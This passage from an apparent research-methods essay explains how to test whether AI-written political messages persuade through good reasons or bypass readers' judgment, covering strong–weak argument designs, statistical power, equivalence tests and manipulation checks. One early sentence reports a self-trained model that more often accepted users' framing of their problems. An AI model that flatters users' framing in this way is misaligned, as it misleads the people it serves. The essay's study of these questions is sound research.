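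A model can also become more consistent without becoming a better judge, so getting the same ratings from it every time does not show that the ratings are right. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma model to write moral arguments that it would itself rate highly. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options in difficult moral choices changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted users' framing of their problems more often.

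Most of these judges were small models or are now old, and the strongest current models may do better. Testing this would be easier with better expert ratings. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of positions in fields such as ethics and politics. Experts rated separately how central the criticised point was and how successful the criticism was, so two people could agree that a criticism succeeds but disagree about how much it matters. The results still depend on which experts are chosen. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores models on similar critiques by how closely they match a single reference rater, so a high score shows agreement with that person.

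On contested issues, a language model is probably more useful for finding specified faults in arguments than for grading them overall. A researcher can check whether it favours one side by planting the same fault in arguments for and against kidney markets. For example, the argument for might cite a single seller who was pleased with the price, and the argument against a single seller who regretted the operation. If the model marks down only the argument against, it is judging the conclusion as well as the argument, as Velez and Liu's participants probably did.

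## How to read a small or null difference

Suppose a language model writes one good and one poor message in favour of the 30 km/h limit. Trained raters confirm which is which, and both messages raise support by 6 percentage points. The equal effects do not by themselves show that the model bypassed people's reason. That conclusion assumes that if its reasons had persuaded people, better reasons would have persuaded them more.

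A small or null difference suggests that people weren't responding to reasons, but only if the strong and weak arguments differed enough to matter, readers could see the difference and were paying attention, and the attitude scale left room for the strong argument to do better. The experiment must also have been large enough to detect the difference. If any of these conditions fails, strong and weak arguments can appear equally persuasive even though people were responding to reasons.

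### Three patterns against a control group

A comparison with people who read nothing narrows the possibilities. The table shows invented averages for support on a 0–100 scale.

| Pattern | No message | Strong message | Weak message | Strong–weak difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions work | 50 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Neither version works | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the strong version works | 50 | 56 | 50 | 6 |

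If neither version changes average support, there is no persuasion to explain. Readers may have weighed both messages and rejected them, or skimmed both. If only the strong version increases support, persuasion depended on something the weak version lacked. If the model had bypassed readers' reasoning, the weak version should have persuaded them too.

Only the first pattern even suggests bypassing, because the weak message persuaded people as much as the strong one did, despite its poorer reasons. But the two versions may also share a good reason. If both mention that children cross the street on their way to school, that reason alone could have produced the 6 points.

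Researchers can misidentify the pattern if they judge by which messages differ significantly from the control group. Suppose the strong message raises support by 4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 6.5, and the weak one raises it by 2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 4.5. This looks like the third pattern because only the strong message has a significant effect. But the difference between the messages is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5, and the data fit the first pattern nearly as well.

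### Other explanations and how to check them

A small or null difference may mean that the versions barely differed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change Americans' minds about immigration in one experiment and school education in another. It used a generic message, a message tailored to the reader, a conversation in which it argued directly, or a "motivational interview", which encourages people to find their own reasons for changing. All four moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points more than the control conditions, and none was clearly better than the others.

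This looks like the first pattern, but Argyle and colleagues had checked that the four approaches used arguments of similar content and quality. People who respond to reasons should find such arguments about equally persuasive. In a strong–weak test, independent raters should instead confirm that the versions differ in quality, and report by how much, before anyone measures persuasion. Otherwise a researcher can explain away any null result by deciding that the weak arguments were not weak enough.

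Fluent AI prose may also have hidden the weak arguments' flaws. Features unrelated to an argument's merits can make it more persuasive. In three studies reported in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques found that arguments were more persuasive when people saw them twice rather than once. To test whether the prose hid the flaws, a researcher can give another group the same claims as a bare list. If the strong list beats the weak one by 5 points but the polished messages tie, the writing probably hid the difference. That result would not fully answer critics of persuasive AI, whose worries include prose that stops people from noticing bad reasons.

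Readers who gave the messages little thought would also show a small difference. The researcher can tell half of them that the limit will apply to their own street, then check that this made them think more, using reading times or listed thoughts. If the strong message is then clearly more persuasive than the weak one in that half, inattention is a good explanation for the original result. If it isn't, even though those readers thought more, inattention is a less likely explanation.

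Some careful readers still miss the flaw, as most of the Dutch students apparently did with the university that had switched to tutorials. Researchers can test for this by pointing out the flaw to half the people who read the poor message. That half would see a note saying that the city installed speed bumps in the month the limit changed, and the other half would see a neutral note of the same length. If support falls among those told about the speed bumps, they cared about the flaw once they knew of it. If they understand the note and their support doesn't change, bypassing becomes more plausible.

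Researchers can also miss a difference when most answers are already near the top of the attitude scale. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated a study in which people holding a heavier clipboard thought it more important for a university to listen to its students. On a scale from 1 to 7, the original averages were 5.27 with the heavy clipboard and 4.21 with the light one, but in the repeat they were 6.16 and 6.14. With both groups so close to the top, even a real effect would have had little room to appear, though the original effect may not have been real. In a persuasion experiment, the control group's answers show whether there is room. If residents already average 95 out of 100, no message can raise the average by more than 5 points, so the researcher should choose a topic on which most people start nearer the middle.

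### How many people the test needs

The remaining explanation is that the sample was too small. Power is the chance that an experiment will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed is roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

where SD is the standard deviation of attitudes. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 1 point takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 1 = 9,800 people per group.

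Measuring attitudes before the message greatly reduces the number of participants needed, because most of the variation comes from people's existing views, which the researcher can then adjust for. If attitudes before and after the message correlate at 0.9, the study needs only 1 − 0.9² = 19% as many participants, or about 1,860 per group.

| Difference to detect (pp) | People per group, no prior measure | People per group, with prior measure | People per cell for an interaction, with prior measure |
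|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,800 | 1,860 | 3,720 |
| 2 | 2,450 | 470 | 930 |
| 5 | 390 | 75 | 150 |

The last column is for a two-by-two experiment, such as one that crosses argument quality with whether the limit applies nearby. An interaction combines the sampling error of four averages instead of two, so detecting one takes twice as many people in each cell as detecting a simple difference of the same size. There are also twice as many cells, so the total rises fourfold, from about 3,700 people to 14,900 for a 1-point effect.

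Interactions are often smaller than the differences that make them up. If the strong message has a 3-point advantage among people who expect the limit on their own street and a 2-point advantage among everyone else, the interaction is only 1 point. An experiment that could easily detect either advantage may have little chance of showing that they differ.

### What size of difference to expect

Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis is the broadest test of the elaboration likelihood model's main prediction. It pooled 134 effects from experiments on argument quality and elaboration. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Carpenter found that strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people processed messages centrally, as the model predicts. The effect was weaker in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message.

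That last result complicates the advice about prior measures. People who have just stated an opinion may want to stay consistent with it, which would shrink the difference being tested. With a correlation of 0.9, a prior measure is still worthwhile unless it shrinks the difference to less than about 44% of its original size (the square root of 0.19). With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is about 87%.

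A meta-analysis can also overstate an effect if journals mostly publish the studies that found one. Large replications avoid this problem, and they have found much smaller effects. Ebersole and colleagues repeated a 1983 experiment in which Cacioppo, Petty and Morris had students read strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams. The replication included 2,365 students at 20 universities that had not taken part in the original.

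Students again rated the strong arguments higher than the weak ones, but the difference was about 0.37 standard deviations, compared with roughly 2.4 in 1983. (Both figures are converted from the published statistics.) These ratings show that students could tell the two sets apart, but they don't directly measure how far anyone's view of the exams moved.

A study with low power can easily miss a real difference. Nine universities found a significant advantage for the strong arguments and eleven did not. With an average of about 59 students per version, each university had roughly a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, so a split like this would be expected if the difference were the same everywhere. A researcher at one of the eleven could have reported that students were insensitive to argument quality, but the pooled data would have contradicted her. This is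 why *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002) favours averaging effect sizes over counting how many studies reached significance.

The 1983 experiment also found that argument quality mattered more to students who enjoy thinking. Ebersole and colleagues found no sign of this interaction (p = 0.72). They used a short, less reliable questionnaire to measure enjoyment of thinking, but doubted that this alone could explain the null result. Petty and Cacioppo pointed to other possible problems, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu then found the interaction using a revised procedure.

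Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, tested the revised procedure on 1,219 people in nine locations. The interaction appeared (p < 0.001) but was small, with an f² (the variation an effect explains divided by the variation left unexplained) of 0.025. The 1983 result implies an f² of about 0.20, eight times as large. The revised procedure did not work significantly better than the earlier one (p = 0.135), so the reason for the first failure remains unclear. A study needs a little over 300 people to detect an f² of 0.025 with 80% power, and about 1,300 if the true value is 0.006, the bottom of the 95% interval.

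When researchers define argument quality by argumentation norms, its pooled correlation with acceptance of a claim is about 0.20, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, across 26 comparisons and some 5,000 people. Stating a message's conclusion explicitly has a smaller effect, which O'Keefe estimated from 17 studies as a correlation of about 0.10, or 0.2 standard deviations.

In experiments on AI and politics, the difference will probably often be smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be 10 points, but a single AI message typically moves political attitudes by only 3 to 6 points. Unless the weak version backfires, the difference between the two versions cannot be larger than the strong version's effect. A difference of 1 to 3 points would be a substantial share of that effect, but samples as small as those in the classic studies would usually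 fail to detect it.

### Showing that two versions persuade equally

A non-significant difference means only that zero is one of the values that fit the data. To claim that two versions persuade about equally, a researcher has to rule out differences large enough to matter, which is the purpose of an equivalence test.

To test whether the strong and weak versions are equivalent, a researcher chooses a margin, say 2 points in either direction, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the strong version's lead is below 2 points, and the other tests whether the weak version's lead is below 2 points. If both results are significant at the 5% level, she can call the versions equivalent within that margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2.

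Two experiments could both find a difference of 0.5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. The larger one also has a prior measure that correlates at 0.9 with the outcome.

| Experiment | People per version | 90% interval (pp) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no prior measure | 100 | −5.3 to 6.3 | Inconclusive |
| Large, with prior measure | 1,000 | −0.3 to 1.3 | Equivalent within 2 points |

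Neither difference is statistically significant. The small experiment's results are consistent with the strong message being 6 points more persuasive, or with the weak one being 5 points more persuasive. Only the large experiment supports the claim that argument quality made little difference to how persuasive these two messages were.

The margin should depend on how much the messages persuade people overall. Argyle and colleagues report that their design could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more. That is precise for research of this kind, but the total effects were only 2.5 to 4 points. If a strong message in a strong–weak test had an effect of 4 points and a weak one had an effect of 2, better reasons would account for half of the strong message's effect. A margin of 2 points would therefore be too wide for effects of this size.

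A stricter margin requires more people. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point, the researcher needs about 2,030 people per version, even with the prior measure and a true difference of zero. She should also choose the margin before seeing the results, so that she can't pick one to fit her interval.

In a very large experiment, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin. If the 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.1 points, better reasons did help a little. Whether that difference is negligible again depends on the total effect, since it would be a small part of a 12-point effect but most of a 1-point effect.

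### Why a few messages are not enough

Even a convincing equivalence result may apply to only two texts. If 10,000 people read one strong message and 10,000 read one weak one, the researcher can compare those two messages very precisely but learns much less about strong and weak arguments in general. The strong message might have an irritating first sentence, or the weak one an unusually persuasive example.

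The 24-model experiment gives an idea of the problem, since the effects of its individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points. If a researcher draws separate strong and weak messages from populations with that spread, the choice of messages adds a standard error of

3.42 × √(2 ÷ number of messages per version)

to the strong–weak difference.

| Messages per version | Standard error from the choice of messages (pp) | 95% margin of error (pp) |
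|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 180 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Recruiting more readers does not reduce these errors. With one message per version, a true general difference of 5 points could easily show up as zero. Detecting a general difference of 1 point with 80% power would take about 180 messages per version. That number is probably lower for today's models, because some messages in that experiment came from small models that wrote garbled text.

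Writing the messages in pairs is more efficient. The researcher takes a good message and changes only the evidence, so the effect of something like an irritating first sentence is the same in both versions and cancels out. The number of pairs needed then depends on how much the strong–weak difference varies from pair to pair. If its standard deviation is 2 points, just over 30 pairs are enough to detect an average difference of 1 point, given plenty of readers for each.

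A language model can also write a new message for every participant. Argyle and colleagues did this, so their results don't depend on how one text happened to be worded. But GPT-4 kept the basic content constant within each approach, and 500 rewordings of the stopping-distance argument are still one argument. To support a claim about argument quality in general, an experiment needs different arguments, on several topics, with several kinds of flaw. If every weak message generalises from a single street, the experiment only tests how people respond to hasty generalisations.

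The analysis also has to treat the messages as a sample, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. A standard comparison of two averages treats only the readers as a sample. If 2,000 people read the same pair of messages, it would produce a narrow confidence interval, even though another pair might have given a different result.

### Asking readers which argument is stronger

Before trusting a null result, many researchers would ask readers whether the strong arguments seemed stronger than the weak ones. This is a manipulation check, a test of whether the experiment varied what it was supposed to vary. It can bring back the circularity of the exam studies, though it seems an obvious precaution.

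*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* reports an experiment meant to make arguments seem strong to some participants and weak to others. As a manipulation check, participants rated how persuasive the arguments were from 1 to 9. The average ratings were 5.07 and 4.38 in one part of the experiment, and 5.03 and 4.53 in the other. This experiment used the ratings as evidence that the arguments differed, while *Many Labs 3* used similar ratings as its outcome, to measure how people responded to the arguments.

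A problem arises when a researcher uses such ratings to decide which messages to keep. Suppose she has 20 pairs of messages, and argumentation experts agree that one message in each pair is clearly better. Readers notice the weaker message's flaw in 8 pairs, where the stronger message leads by 6 points. They miss it in the other 12, where the two messages tie. The average difference across all 20 pairs is 8 × 6 ÷ 20 = 2.4 points.

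If she drops the 12 pairs that readers rated as equally strong, on the grounds that the manipulation failed, the difference rises to 6 points. But she has then removed the cases where people failed to respond to better reasons. The remaining 8 pairs show only that people respond to flaws they notice, which she could have guessed. If readers had missed the flaw in all 20 pairs, she would have dropped every pair, so no result could have counted against reason-responsiveness.

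*An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength* (2022) found that explicit ratings of strength reflected differences in quality that the researchers had built into the arguments, and predicted whether people accepted the claims. But such ratings may partly measure acceptance itself, since people tend to rate arguments more highly when they agree with the conclusion.

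A manipulation rated as strong can also have a small effect. According to Simply Psychology's summary of Carpenter's meta-analysis, ratings of how strong the studies' manipulations were did not reliably predict the size of their effects.

To avoid the circularity, people other than the readers should decide whether a pair belongs in the experiment, by checking the messages for specific faults. For the speed limit, raters could check whether the message compares the streets with similar ones, and whether something else changed in the same month. Every pair that passes stays in the analysis, whatever readers later think of it.

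Asking readers to rate the arguments after they report their attitudes can help explain the result. If they rate the good and poor messages as equally strong, they probably missed the flaws, and the next experiment should point them out. If they rate the poor messages as much weaker but support the limit just as much, they noticed something wrong and it didn't affect their support. That would be much better evidence of bypassing than a null result alone, provided that both versions raised support more than the control condition did and the interval around the difference was narrow.
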